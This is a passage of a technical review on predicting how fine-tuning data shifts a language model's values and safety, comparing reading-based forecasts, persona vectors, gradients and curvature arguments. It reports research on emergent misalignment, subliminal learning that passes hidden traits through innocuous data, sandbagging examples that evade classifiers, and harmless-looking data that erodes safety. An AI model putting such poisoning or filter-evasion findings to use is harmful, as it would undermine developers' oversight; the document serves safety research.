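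The 17 frontier models forecast poorly when asked directly, even with 100 training examples in the prompt, so a model that reads well doesn't necessarily forecast well. But GPT-5.6 Sol reached an AUC of 0.785 when it received the four signals. Most of the improvement in ranking therefore came from the signals, while the regression mainly made the probabilities more accurate. The self-forecasting result is harder to interpret because the test models were weaker than the frontier models and may be worse at forecasting in general.

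Reading the training data helps a developer choose between datasets, even though the base rate alone beat every frontier model asked directly. The base rate for sycophancy is the same for every dataset, so it can't show which dataset will cause sycophancy. When comparing cases with the same failure mode, its AUC was exactly 0.5. Adding the starting rate raised the AUC to 0.700, and adding a signal from reading raised it to 0.800.

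Reading the training data did not help with comparisons within one dataset, where the AUC was 0.841 without reading and 0.842 with it. A developer who has already chosen the medical data and wants to know which failures to expect would get almost the same ranking without reading it.

The forecaster also has little information about the model being trained. Three of its four signals are the same for every model, and the fourth, the starting rate, has only a small effect. Chen and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the variation in outcomes in their training set came from how particular models responded to particular datasets, although this figure includes noise in the labels. Gradients and activations could in principle capture some of this variation, because they come from the model the developer is about to train.

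Another way to learn about the model is to train it briefly. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combines statistics about the dataset with measurements from a short trial run. Across more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this predicted performance better than extrapolating from the start of each run. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) uses a longer stretch of training, giving language models the first 20% of a run to forecast from. On fine-tuning runs, the best of them had a skill score of 0.63 to 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a curve-fitting method. Both papers forecast how well training will go, and neither shows that a short run can reveal unwanted changes in values.

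### Using the forecasts to filter data

Chen and colleagues also used their signals to remove harmful examples from a mix of 500 harmless examples, 250 sycophantic answers about business, and 250 deliberately poor coding answers, known as sandbagging. Without the signals, a language-model classifier caught only 2% of the sandbagging examples. A more neutral prompt raised this to 9%, and the signals raised it to 21%, but the classifier still missed most of them.

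They then filtered 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. All of the conversations had passed OpenAI's moderation filter, but their method removed 244. On the multiple-choice questions, all four models tested showed less added misalignment when trained on the rest than when trained on the full set. The reduction was only 1.1 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B and less than 0.3 points for the other three.

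Removing 244 conversations at random is a stricter comparison, because it controls for the amount of data. Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on a slightly different set of models. The forecast-based filter beat random removal for Qwen3.5-4B and Nemotron-3 Super, but random removal did better for GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning had added almost no misalignment to a fourth model. When the researchers replaced 10% of the conversations with sycophantic ones, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another. The effects on ordinary UltraChat may therefore be small partly because there was little to remove.

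The benefit is less clear in open-ended conversations. Chen and colleagues tested this with Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. One model holds a long conversation with the model being tested, and another rates how concerning the tested model's behaviour is on a scale from 1 to 10. Across 1,500 audits of GPT-4.1, the average rating was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the full dataset and 2.91 after training on the filtered one. The difference between the full and filtered datasets is well within the margin of error. In shorter audits of ten turns, filtering showed no advantage.

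This weakens the case for both the forecasts and the filter. The forecaster learned from multiple-choice results, and a model can choose a misaligned answer slightly more often without behaving noticeably worse in conversation. All the training was SFT on 1,000 examples, so the results may not extend to DPO or to much larger datasets.

### What a reader can miss

The benchmark probably makes reading look easier than it is. When Chen and colleagues built the ten flawed datasets, they kept an answer only if GPT-5, which was also the forecaster's auditor, could identify the flaw in it. The auditor therefore never had to find a flaw it couldn't recognize. A second check did remove answers that a safety monitor would flag, so the flaws aren't blatant.

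Surprising results can be harder to predict by reading the data. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, recalls a small survey in which people did not expect the result. He also describes fine-tuning a model on about 90 harmless answers about a person's life and tastes, such as a favourite composer. Together the answers matched Hitler's biography, and the model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views. A filter that checks one example at a time would flag none of them, but someone who reads the whole set might well guess the identity. This is a good reason to audit whole datasets, as Chen and colleagues do.

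Subliminal learning is a more serious problem for this approach. In Evans's example, a model that liked owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers came to like owls too. The effect was much stronger when both models came from the same base model. If the numbers had some hidden meaning, unrelated models should have learned it as well. The effect therefore seems to depend on the parameters the two models share, which a reader can't see in the text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) partly addresses this with SALVE, a method that uses automated optimization to describe such effects as readable prompts. In mixtures with unrelated data, SALVE identified the hidden trait whenever the data still changed the second model.

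None of this shows that geometry works better on ordinary data, and AlignmentForecastBench can't settle the question because Chen and colleagues ran no gradient or activation predictor on it. They point out that activation-based predictors, such as the one that adds a dataset's average to the model's activations, can't run on proprietary models. But four of the five test models have public weights, so a comparison could be run on those four.

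Filtering experiments that compare the two approaches directly have given mixed results. A language-model judge did best on the emergent misalignment data in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. But in Goodfire's experiments on OLMo 2, removing or relabelling the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful behaviour more when the pairs were ranked by activations than when they were ranked by a judge.

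### Training a model to predict its own generalization

Another option is to give the model some of the training examples in a prompt before training it, ask it a test question, and use its answer as the forecast. This works if learning from a prompt resembles learning from fine-tuning. Jiao, Gao and colleagues found in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* that prompting can replace gradient-based scores for selecting data, but only under conditions that depend on how similar the data is. The two kinds of learning tend to differ when the test question is far from the training data. For example, putting insecure code in a model's prompt generally doesn't cause the broad misalignment that fine-tuning on it can.

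Researchers have tried to close this gap with further training. They took 100 areas of advice, such as careers and finance, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on slightly harmful advice in each. They then gave the original model a few examples from one copy's training data and a question from a different area, and trained it to produce the answer that copy had given. For example, the original model might see bad career advice and a question about how much to invest. If the copy trained on that advice recommended putting everything into shares, the original model learns to predict that reply.

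The researchers trained the forecaster on 50 areas and tested it on the other 50. A judge rated how harmful the predicted and actual answers were. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the trained forecaster came closer to the actual ratings than the same model without the extra training. It also beat a simple baseline that used real answers from fine-tuned copies but ignored which area each copy had trained on. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the forecaster did worse than that baseline. A 14-billion-parameter model also did well on everyday preferences. For instance, training on artistic career dreams made a model more likely to choose creative ways to handle stress.

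A person could probably have guessed most of these effects. The researchers wanted to test the method on more surprising ones, including several from Evans's group, but they couldn't reproduce them in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The method also requires many fine-tuning runs before it can forecast anything, so it would save a developer work only if the trained forecaster stayed accurate on many later datasets.

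## How the predictors compare on the same training runs

The results so far come from different models, datasets and measures of success, so they are weak evidence about which predictor works best. Liu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They produced 460 fine-tuned models, each trained on a single value, measured how adherence to 66 values changed, and compared five predictors on the same results.

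### From a constitution to 66 values

The values come from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Liu and colleagues started with 211 behaviours that other researchers had extracted from it. A language model screened these and kept a behaviour only if it was a coherent trait, a single exchange could reveal it, and a model could produce its opposite without refusing. That left 106 behaviours, and removing near-duplicates and a few unsuitable entries reduced the list to 66.

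Many of these values concern honesty, such as giving frank feedback on creative work. Others concern manner or usefulness, such as avoiding padding, or giving substantive medical information instead of sending every user to a clinician. The developer of the medical-honesty model would find close matches, including acknowledging uncertainty instead of stating unsupported claims as fact, and explaining gaps and limitations instead of silently giving partial help. Transfer from the first of these two to the second is one entry in the generalization matrix.

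The screening also excluded some of the most serious behaviours. For example, a model asked to help with biological weapons will usually refuse, which leaves no example of the opposite behaviour to compare with the refusal. The results therefore mostly concern everyday conduct.

### Training on one value at a time

The base models were Olmo-3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (8 and 30 billion). For SFT, Qwen3.6-27B wrote 5,000 conversations for each value while instructed to put that value above everything else.

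For DPO, Liu and colleagues took about 335,000 preference pairs from six public datasets and had Qwen3.6-27B judge which response in each pair better followed each value. They assigned each pair to at most one value, favouring the values for which the judge had the clearest preference. This gave 4,000 pairs each for 49 values, which is why the matrix has 49 rows but 66 columns. Before DPO, they fine-tuned each base model on about 20,000 ordinary examples, filtered to remove any that touched on one of the 66 values.

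The SFT conversations show a model that treats one value as its overriding priority, while the DPO pairs are ordinary responses that happen to differ on that value. Any difference between the SFT and DPO results could therefore come from the data as well as from the training method.

### Measuring transfer with conflicts between values

The scenarios that set two values against each other come from ConflictScope, a method introduced in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate et al., 2026). In one, a gardener who has read conflicting advice about pruning roses before a frost demands a clear yes or no. A confident recommendation would suit a value such as giving direct answers, but not one such as acknowledging uncertainty. A judge model rates which action the reply favours. A model's adherence to a value is its average score, from 0 to 1, over the scenarios that involve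 that value.

Let $a$ be adherence to value $j$ before training and $a'$ adherence after training on value $i$. The entry in the matrix is

$$G_{ij} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the remaining gap to 1, so it scores 0.5. Declines are divided by the starting value instead, because a value near 1 can fall much further than it can rise. A drop from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore scores -0.44, whereas dividing by the remaining gap would give -4. The original ConflictScope score divided by the remaining gap for both rises and declines, which produced an entry of -6.2 for Qwen3-8B with DPO. The choice has little effect on a rank correlation because the two versions rank the entries almost identically.

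For Qwen3-8B with DPO, the average score was 0.33 for the value being trained, and the average size of the change in other values was 0.18, more than half as much. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* rated 24 traits separately instead of making them compete, and found that the average effect on other traits was about a quarter of the intended effect. Competition between values probably explains some of the difference.

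However, these side effects mostly reflect how training on one value changes the priority of a second value over all the others, not how often the trained value is chosen over the tested one in direct comparisons. Only 6,255 scenarios compare two of the 49 values used for training. That is about five for each pair, or roughly 2% of the scenarios for any one value.

### Five ways to compare two values

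Each predictor represents a value as a vector and uses the cosine between two vectors to predict transfer. The simplest applies a sentence-embedding model to the written definitions of the values. A second applies the same embedding model to example responses that follow each value. Neither uses the internals of the model being trained.

The other three predictors do. One uses persona vectors, extracted from the model's own responses for and against each value. Another, the weight method, fine-tunes one copy of a model towards the value and a second copy away from it, then subtracts one set of parameters from the other. It requires training for every value, so it is less useful as a forecast.

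The last method, labelled "gradient", is a variant of one in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*. It takes a response that follows the value and one that opposes it, and computes the gradient of the DPO loss for that pair with respect to the activations at one layer. This gradient shows how the activations would have to change to make the model prefer the first response. A full parameter gradient also depends on how the parameters produce those activations.

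The difference can be large. For a single weight matrix and a single word fragment, with input $x$ and gradient $\delta$ at the layer's output, the dot product of the parameter gradients for two values is

$$(\delta_A \cdot \delta_B)(x_A \cdot x_B)$$

The activation version keeps only the first factor. Suppose honesty about medicine and honesty about code require similar changes in activations, with a cosine of 0.8, but the inputs to the layer are very different, with a cosine of 0.1. The activation gradients suggest strong transfer. But the parameter gradients have a cosine of only 0.08, so an update that makes the medical answers more honest would barely affect the answers about code. The comparison by Liu and colleagues therefore doesn't test the gradient cosine between tasks. It also doesn't include influence estimates.

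### What a correlation of 0.45 means

The table gives Spearman correlations from Liu and colleagues, excluding each value's effect on itself. It also shows how well one set of training runs predicts another.

| Source of the forecast | Correlation with measured transfer |
|---|---|
| Same training method and data, different base model | 0.87–0.94 |
| Limit for any symmetric predictor | 0.89 |
| Other training method and its data | 0.58–0.69 |
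| Best activation-based methods | 0.45 |
| Embeddings of value descriptions | 0.05 |

A rank correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks. If the scores roughly follow bell curves and two pairs of values are chosen at random, the pair with the higher cosine will show more transfer about 65% of the time. With description embeddings, this happens about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The activation-based methods would help a developer decide which side effects to test for first, but a low cosine would be a poor reason to skip a test.

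Persona vectors and activation gradients performed best. Embeddings of example responses did significantly worse than these activation-based methods, but much better than description embeddings from the same embedding model. So some of the activation-based methods' advantage over description embeddings comes from using examples of behaviour, and the rest comes from using the model's activations.

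The 0.05 is also a weak test of how well one can forecast by reading, since it reflects only how alike two definitions sound. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Claude Opus 5.5 read the definitions and test questions for 24 traits and forecast the effects of SFT without seeing any results. Its best forecasts correlated at about 0.35 with the measured effects. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.45 because the traits and models were different, but it suggests that a good reader would narrow the gap considerably.

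### Using the actual training pairs

The predictors compare values rather than datasets, because Liu and colleagues extracted the persona vectors and gradients from responses they had generated for that purpose. Two datasets meant to teach the same value would therefore get the same forecast, even if one was badly flawed.

Liu and colleagues also tried using the actual DPO pairs instead of generated responses for the two smaller models. Persona vectors improved slightly, but not significantly, and the gradient method became significantly worse. The gradient method should have improved, because the one-step argument for it is about the data that the developer will train on. They suggest that the generated responses contrast more sharply. The two responses in a real preference pair may differ in length, tone and accuracy as well as in the value, and all of these differences affect the gradient.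 But they also affect training, so a good predictor ought to benefit from including them. A measurement closer to the training process therefore does not necessarily give a better forecast, although this result concerns activation gradients only.

### Why a cosine can't predict one-way transfer

If training on honesty raises humility by 0.3 but training on humility raises honesty by only 0.1, a cosine gives the same forecast for both. At best, it matches the average of the two effects. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated their ceiling of 0.89 by correlating each matrix of these effects with a symmetric version of itself. The ceiling ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 across the eight combinations of model and training method.

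This limit is more generous than it looks. Let $r$ be the ordinary linear correlation between each entry and its mirror image. If all entries vary equally, the correlation between an entry and the average of the two is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + r}{2}}$$

The limit would be 0.71 even if the two directions were completely unrelated, because each entry makes up half of its own average. A limit of 0.89 corresponds to $r$ of about 0.58, so transfer between values was only moderately symmetric. The predictors reached only 0.45, however, so most of their shortfall must have causes other than symmetry.

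Elsewhere, one-way transfer seems more common. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* used the effect of trait B on trait A to predict the effect of A on B, with a correlation of 0.56 for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, but only 0.18 for SFT. By the formula above, a symmetric predictor could reach at most about 0.77 for SFT. Each SFT run used only 50 examples and one random seed, so some of the asymmetry could be noise. But the effects of the same SFT runs on other models predicted these effects with a correlation of 0.71, so noise can't explain most of the asymmetry.

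Training on one trait can affect another much more than the reverse. In that work, training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 standardized units, while training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. A developer who measured only the second effect would conclude that the traits were almost unrelated. Projection difference can, in principle, give a different prediction for each direction, because it compares a dataset for one trait with a vector for another, and swapping the traits changes both.

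### Agreement between models

Liu and colleagues also computed the cosines between persona vectors for each combination of base model and training method. The average correlation between pairs of the resulting tables was 0.84, and the lowest was 0.75. The models therefore represent the relations between these values in similar ways, so a developer could compute the forecast on one model and use it for another.

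This weakens one argument for looking inside a model, that doing so reveals how that particular model will respond. There was little model-specific response to find here, because the measured transfer was also very similar across models. For DPO, the results for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo correlated with those for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo at 0.93. A developer who can train a small model on the same data would get a much better forecast than any of the five predictors gave.

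The agreement could be lower in practice, because all the models shared the same training data, test scenarios and judge, and none had been through a company's full post-training. Differences between models may have mattered more in Chen and colleagues' forecasting benchmark, which includes finished assistants such as GPT-4.1.

The effects of training can also be predicted without any training, by giving the model a system prompt that asks for the trait and then measuring its other traits. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* reports a correlation of 0.58 between this method's predictions and the effects of SFT. The method takes more test runs than computing a cosine, but it measures behaviour directly and can capture one-way effects.

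### An earlier estimate of 0.32

An earlier post from the same project, *may research note*, reported a lower correlation for persona vectors, about 0.32. It covered nine prohibitions, such as not telling white lies and not using stereotypes, and its main tests used DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. Nine prohibitions give only 72 ordered pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.10 to 0.51, so the two estimates are compatible.

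Persona vectors scored 0.32 in the post and 0.45 in the later work. The post compares its score with a "realistic ceiling" of about 0.63, which is how well training a different model predicted the results. The comparable figure in the later work is the agreement between models, about 0.9, and not the 0.89, which measures the loss from assuming symmetry. Persona vectors therefore did about half as well as training another model in both cases, so the rise from 0.32 to 0.45 may be due more to cleaner measurements of transfer than to a better predictor.

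### Grouping values and testing robustness

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the same vectors are useful for sorting values into broad groups. They used persona vectors from a larger Olmo model to sort 266 values, observed in real conversations with Claude, into four groups. They applied the same method to the 49 trained values and checked whether values in the same group had similar effects when trained. They scored each grouping by how many standard deviations it was above random groupings of the same sizes. Persona vectors scored 2.61, compared with 1.62 for a taxonomy in which a language model assigns each value to a category and 0.95 for an existing taxonomy that uses sentence embeddings. For Olmo-3-32B with DPO, persona vectors had almost no advantage over the language model's categories, scoring 2.15 to their 2.12.

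A second test used models trained on several values at once. Liu and colleagues defined the coherence of a set of values as the average pairwise cosine between their persona vectors. They chose 64 sets of six values, trained Qwen3-8B on each set by DPO, and measured how well the model kept to its values under pressure. In the test, the conversation already contains a reply that violates one of the trained values, and the user asks to hear more. A robust model returns to its values instead of continuing to violate them.

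Coherence had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with robustness, after adjusting for how well each model followed its values without the planted reply. With description embeddings, the correlation was 0.12 and not statistically significant. Two other measures of robustness gave higher correlations for persona vectors (0.58 and 0.62).

The 0.43 probably overstates how much coherence matters for a typical set of values, because Liu and colleagues deliberately chose sets from across the whole range of coherence, while most random sets fall near the middle, where differences are smaller. Coherence itself might also not be the cause, since coherent sets may contain kinds of value that are easier to maintain under pressure. The result is a reason for the medical-honesty developer to check whether a second value, such as reassuring anxious patients, has a persona vector that points away from honesty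 before training on both.

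## Whether gradients measured before training stay informative

The argument for using gradients applies to a single training step, but the developer wants to forecast a run of hundreds or thousands. Critics argue that gradients measured at the start soon go out of date, so tasks that look compatible or unrelated before training can still interfere later. Defenders reply that fine-tuning changes a model so little that its starting gradients remain a fair guide. The results on emergent misalignment favour the critics, since Reddy and colleagues' influence scores mostly failed in models that had not yet been fine-tuned.

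### The curvature term

The one-step rule treats B's loss as a constant slope. A better approximation adds a term for how the slope changes along the step:

$$L_B(\theta - s\,g_A) - L_B(\theta) \approx -s\,(g_A \cdot g_B) + \frac{s^2}{2}\, g_A^\top H_B\, g_A$$

Here $H_B$ is the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss. The new term is positive if the loss curves upwards along the step, so it can turn a predicted fall into a rise.

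In the original toy example, $g_A = (3, 4)$ and $g_B = (4, -2)$, with a dot product of 4. Suppose $H_B$ has 10 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then $g_A^\top H_B\, g_A = 10 \times 9 + 100 \times 16 = 1{,}690$. At a step size of 0.01, the slope lowers B's loss by 0.04 but the curvature raises it by about 0.085, so the loss rises by about 0.045 even though the cosine is positive. At a step size of 0.001, the loss falls by about 0.003.

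Smaller steps don't solve the problem, because they add up. If $g_A$ stayed constant, ten steps of size 0.001 would lead to the same point as one step of size 0.01. B's loss would fall for the first two steps, then rise, passing its starting value by the fifth. Over the ten steps, the cosine between the two gradients would go from 0.18 to about -0.37. A measurement before training would correctly predict the sign of the change in B's loss over the first few steps, but not over the whole run.

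*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* measured both terms in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. After fine-tuning, the model trained on pretraining data again, which tends to undo what it learned from fine-tuning. The curvature term mattered more when the fine-tuning data had contained less pretraining data. This suggests the one-step rule is least reliable for narrow fine-tuning, the kind that causes emergent misalignment.

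Adam adds to the uncertainty because it rescales each step using running averages of past gradients, which don't exist before training. Loss is also only an indirect measure of behaviour.

### How training can turn towards safety directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses curvature to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. Earlier work suggests that safety depends on a small set of directions in parameter space. If a model with a billion parameters had 1,000 such directions, only about a millionth of a random update's squared length would lie along them. Fine-tuning on mathematics often weakens safety, even though this estimate implies that it should have almost no effect.

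Their explanation is that an update can start at right angles to the safety directions and then turn towards them. Suppose safety depends only on a model's second parameter, and the fine-tuning gradient is $(4, 0)$. A first step of size 0.01 moves the first parameter by -0.04 and doesn't affect safety. But if the slope along the second parameter rises by 5 for each unit increase in the first, that slope is now -0.2, and the second step moves the second parameter by 0.002. The third step moves it by about another 0.004, and the drift keeps getting faster.

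More generally, let $g$ be the fine-tuning gradient at the start, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, and $t$ the step size times the number of steps. For very small steps,

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g$$

Even if $g$ has no component in the safety directions, $Hg$ can have one, and the effect of that component grows with the square of training time. Here the curvature is that of the task the developer trains on, whereas in the previous example it was that of the other task.

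The formal result measures safety by the probability the model gives to ideal responses. For simplicity, it assumes that the starting model matches the ideal, though a weaker condition is enough. A small parameter change $\Delta$ then reduces safety by about $\frac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sharply the model's response probabilities change as the parameters move in each direction.

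Springer and colleagues add three conditions:

- $F$ is large in only a few directions, which are the safety directions.
- The component of $g$ in those directions is at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
- The component of $Hg$ in those directions, weighted by $F$, is at least $\gamma$.

With $P$ as the projection onto the safety directions, they show that for small $t$

$$\lVert F^{1/2} P\,(\theta(t) - \theta(0)) \rVert \ge \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3)$$

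The loss of safety depends on the square of this drift, so they conclude that it grows at least as fast as $t^4$. At that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16.

The proof doesn't fully establish this law. It subtracts an error that may grow as $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ for small $t$. At $t = 0.1$, $t^3$ is 0.001 and $t^4$ is 0.0001. The bound on the drift also guarantees nothing until $t$ exceeds $2\varepsilon/\gamma$, although the result covers only small $t$. Springer and colleagues describe the loss of safety as "structurally inevitable", but they assume in their third condition that training turns towards the safety directions. Still, the argument shows that a right angle at the start doesn't guarantee safety later.

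If the gradient has a substantial component in the safety directions from the start, the same reasoning gives a loss that grows as $t^2$. *The Geometry of Forgetting* also derives a quadratic law, for repeatedly adapted models. Springer and colleagues didn't measure how quickly safety declined during training, so their experiments can't show which law applies.

Instead, they compared models after training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, both with LoRA and by updating all parameters. A judge model then rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful:

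| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Instructions picked by gradient | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
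| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. However, Llama's score was essentially unchanged after LoRA fine-tuning on two of the harmless datasets.

The overlap score for each fine-tuned model, $\Delta^\top F \Delta$, was computed from the actual change in its weights. With full fine-tuning, the score was clearly higher for bad advice and openly harmful answers than for the harmless datasets. It didn't clearly separate the instructions picked by gradient from harmless data, even though those instructions made Llama about as harmful as the bad advice did. A developer would most need a warning in a case like this, because the text looks harmless. Mathematics had low overlap, yet it raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42. With LoRA, the overlap score had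 no clear relationship to harmfulness.

These experiments are weak evidence for the theory. The overlap score requires the trained weights, so a developer can compute it before safety testing but not before training. It also grows with the size of the update, so it may partly measure how far each dataset moved the model. The evidence that safety depends on few directions is also weak, because Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ from only 100 safe responses. If they used one gradient per response, the estimate could have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however many directions matter for safety.

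They didn't measure $Hg$, which they say would take too much computation. It may be more feasible than they suggest, since standard software can multiply $H$ by a single vector without building the full matrix. Measuring $Hg$ before training and checking whether it predicts the loss of safety would be a much better test.

Other work supports parts of this account. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that a few harmless-looking examples with conflicting gradients can break safety, but that safety can also break without them. It attributes the damage to curvature becoming concentrated in later layers. However, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the geometric structure of their loss on harmful content. The safety directions may therefore stay useful even if the model's path turns towards them.

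Springer and colleagues' argument is a bigger problem for forecasts than for defences. They note that a defence based on projection must keep updating the directions it protects. SafeGrad recomputes its safety gradient at every training step, so it can adjust when the training path changes direction. A forecast can use only the gradients measured before training.

### Gradient conflict and test accuracy

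Measuring gradients throughout training would keep the measurements current, but *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) found that this may not be enough to make them informative. Mueller et al. split CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, into 20 tasks of five categories each, such as telling different kinds of fish apart.

They chose three target tasks and trained each one together with randomly chosen sets of other tasks, for totals of 2, 5, 10 and 20 tasks. During training, they measured the cosine between the target's gradient and the combined gradient of all the tasks. When the cosine was lower, optimization tended to go worse, with the loss more sensitive to small parameter changes and gradients varying more between examples. But the cosine had almost no correlation with test accuracy on the target. For the fish task,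 the set with the least similar gradients gave the highest accuracy.

An experiment by Mueller and colleagues helps explain how this can happen. They trained a classifier on half of a dataset of clothing images, on the whole dataset, and on the whole dataset with the second half's labels shuffled. At the same training loss, adding the correctly labeled images made the model more accurate on new images, while adding the shuffled ones made it less accurate. These differences appeared while the training loss was still over 1,000 times its final value. So even early in training, the training loss doesn't show how well a model will do on new examples.

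They also found that PCGrad, which removes conflicts between gradients, significantly changed accuracy on only four of the CIFAR-100 tasks. On those four, it made the loss less sensitive to parameter changes whether accuracy went up or down. Reducing conflict can therefore improve some measures of optimization without improving accuracy.

The number of tasks could explain part of the result on gradient similarity. The combined gradient includes the target's gradient, and its cosine with that gradient tends to fall as the number of tasks grows. If all the gradients had equal length and were at right angles, the cosine would be 0.71 with two tasks and 0.22 with 20. Low similarity may therefore partly indicate that the model saw more images, which can help it learn useful features.

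The developer's problem also differs in important ways from the one Mueller and colleagues studied. They used image tasks and small language tasks, not aligned chat models, and tested gradient similarity only on images. They trained on all the tasks together, while the developer wants to know how training on medical honesty alone affects honesty about code. They also used gradients from training examples, whereas the developer could use held-out coding questions. Weber and colleagues ran a test closer to the developer's question and found a correlation of about 0.7, though with very short training runs. The image results are therefore a reason to doubt that gradient conflict reliably predicts harm, but they are not strong evidence that it fails for alignment training.

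### Whether fine-tuning stays close to linear

Defenders of gradient forecasts can reply that fine-tuning may change a model too little for curvature to matter much. If the parameters stay close to their starting values $\theta_0$, the model's output $f$ on a text $x$ is approximately

$$f(x; \theta) \approx f(x; \theta_0) + \nabla f(x; \theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

In a linearized model, the gradients of the outputs never change during training, so measurements from before training stay valid. The dot products of these gradients for all pairs of texts form the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which a developer could use to calculate the result of a whole training run in advance. The spillover theorem of Awasthi and colleagues makes a similar assumption, that the model stays close to its starting point. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites evidence that language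 model fine-tuning is nearly linear, but warns that linearized networks are unrealistic in important ways. For example, ordinary networks can learn new features, and provably need less data as a result.

Even if fine-tuning were perfectly linear, one cosine between task gradients wouldn't be enough to predict transfer. The gradient of the loss depends partly on the model's errors, which change as it learns, so examples that dominate the gradient at first may contribute almost nothing later. A loss such as squared error is also curved even when the model's outputs are linear in its parameters, so the toy example above could occur in a linearized model. An NTK calculation tracks the errors through training, while the cosine uses only the errors at the start. Evidence for linearity therefore supports forecasts based on the NTK more than those based on the gradient cosine.

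*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) tests how linear fine-tuning is. The researchers trained RoBERTa-base, an older model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA and a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters. On a sentiment task, the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearized models was 2.79 without a penalty, 2.30 with a strong penalty and 1.71 with a very strong one. Accuracy fell from 91.6% without a penalty to 91.2% with the strong penalty and 89.3% with the very strong one. However, weaker penalties widened the gap, to as much as 3.40, so the relationship between the penalty and the gap isn't as simple as the theory suggests.

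The developer could therefore also change the training to make it easier to forecast. A penalty strong enough to make the model more linear may reduce accuracy only slightly. But Rahimi Afzal and colleagues say that fine-tuning isn't always close to linear without such a penalty. They also used the NTK to predict performance on the training task, not transfer to other tasks.

*On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that gradients keep their direction. On seven image tasks, the first pass through the data contributed the largest share of the total gradient length. Gradients from the first five passes all had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the gradient from the first pass. The paper's theory assumes plain gradient descent, so it doesn't exactly cover Adam.

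A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. In the toy example, the gradients of the two tasks started about 80 degrees apart, so a turn of that size could take them well past 90 degrees and reverse the predicted effect. The risk is greatest for tasks weakly related to the training data, because their gradients start nearly at a right angle to the training gradient.

Several studies have found small errors in linear approximations of trained models. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) used a linear approximation to estimate how performance would change with different combinations of training tasks. The approximation's average error ranged from 0.43% in a reinforcement learning test to 2.40% in modular arithmetic. But an error of 2% would still be serious if the side effect changed the output by only 1%. The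 paper also found that the combined effect of several tasks isn't always the sum of their separate effects. A method that allows for interactions between tasks had a 25% higher correlation with the results of retraining than methods that add the separate effects.

The model's starting point also matters. *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024) found that a linear approximation worked for 12 language models, but tested it only after training each model on all the tasks together. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) tested the approximation on models whose weights had moved by 0.05% to 0.25%. A developer could check whether a similar past run stayed within that range, but these results don't show that the approximation holds for larger changes.

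A forecast that gets the sizes of effects wrong can also be useful, because it can still rank them correctly if its errors don't vary much between behaviours. Suppose the one-step rule predicts that two losses will fall by 0.04 and 0.01, but curvature adds 0.085 to both. The losses then rise by 0.045 and 0.075, but their predicted order is still correct, which is enough to choose which behaviours to test first. If curvature affected only the first loss, the order would be reversed.

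### Following influence through the whole run

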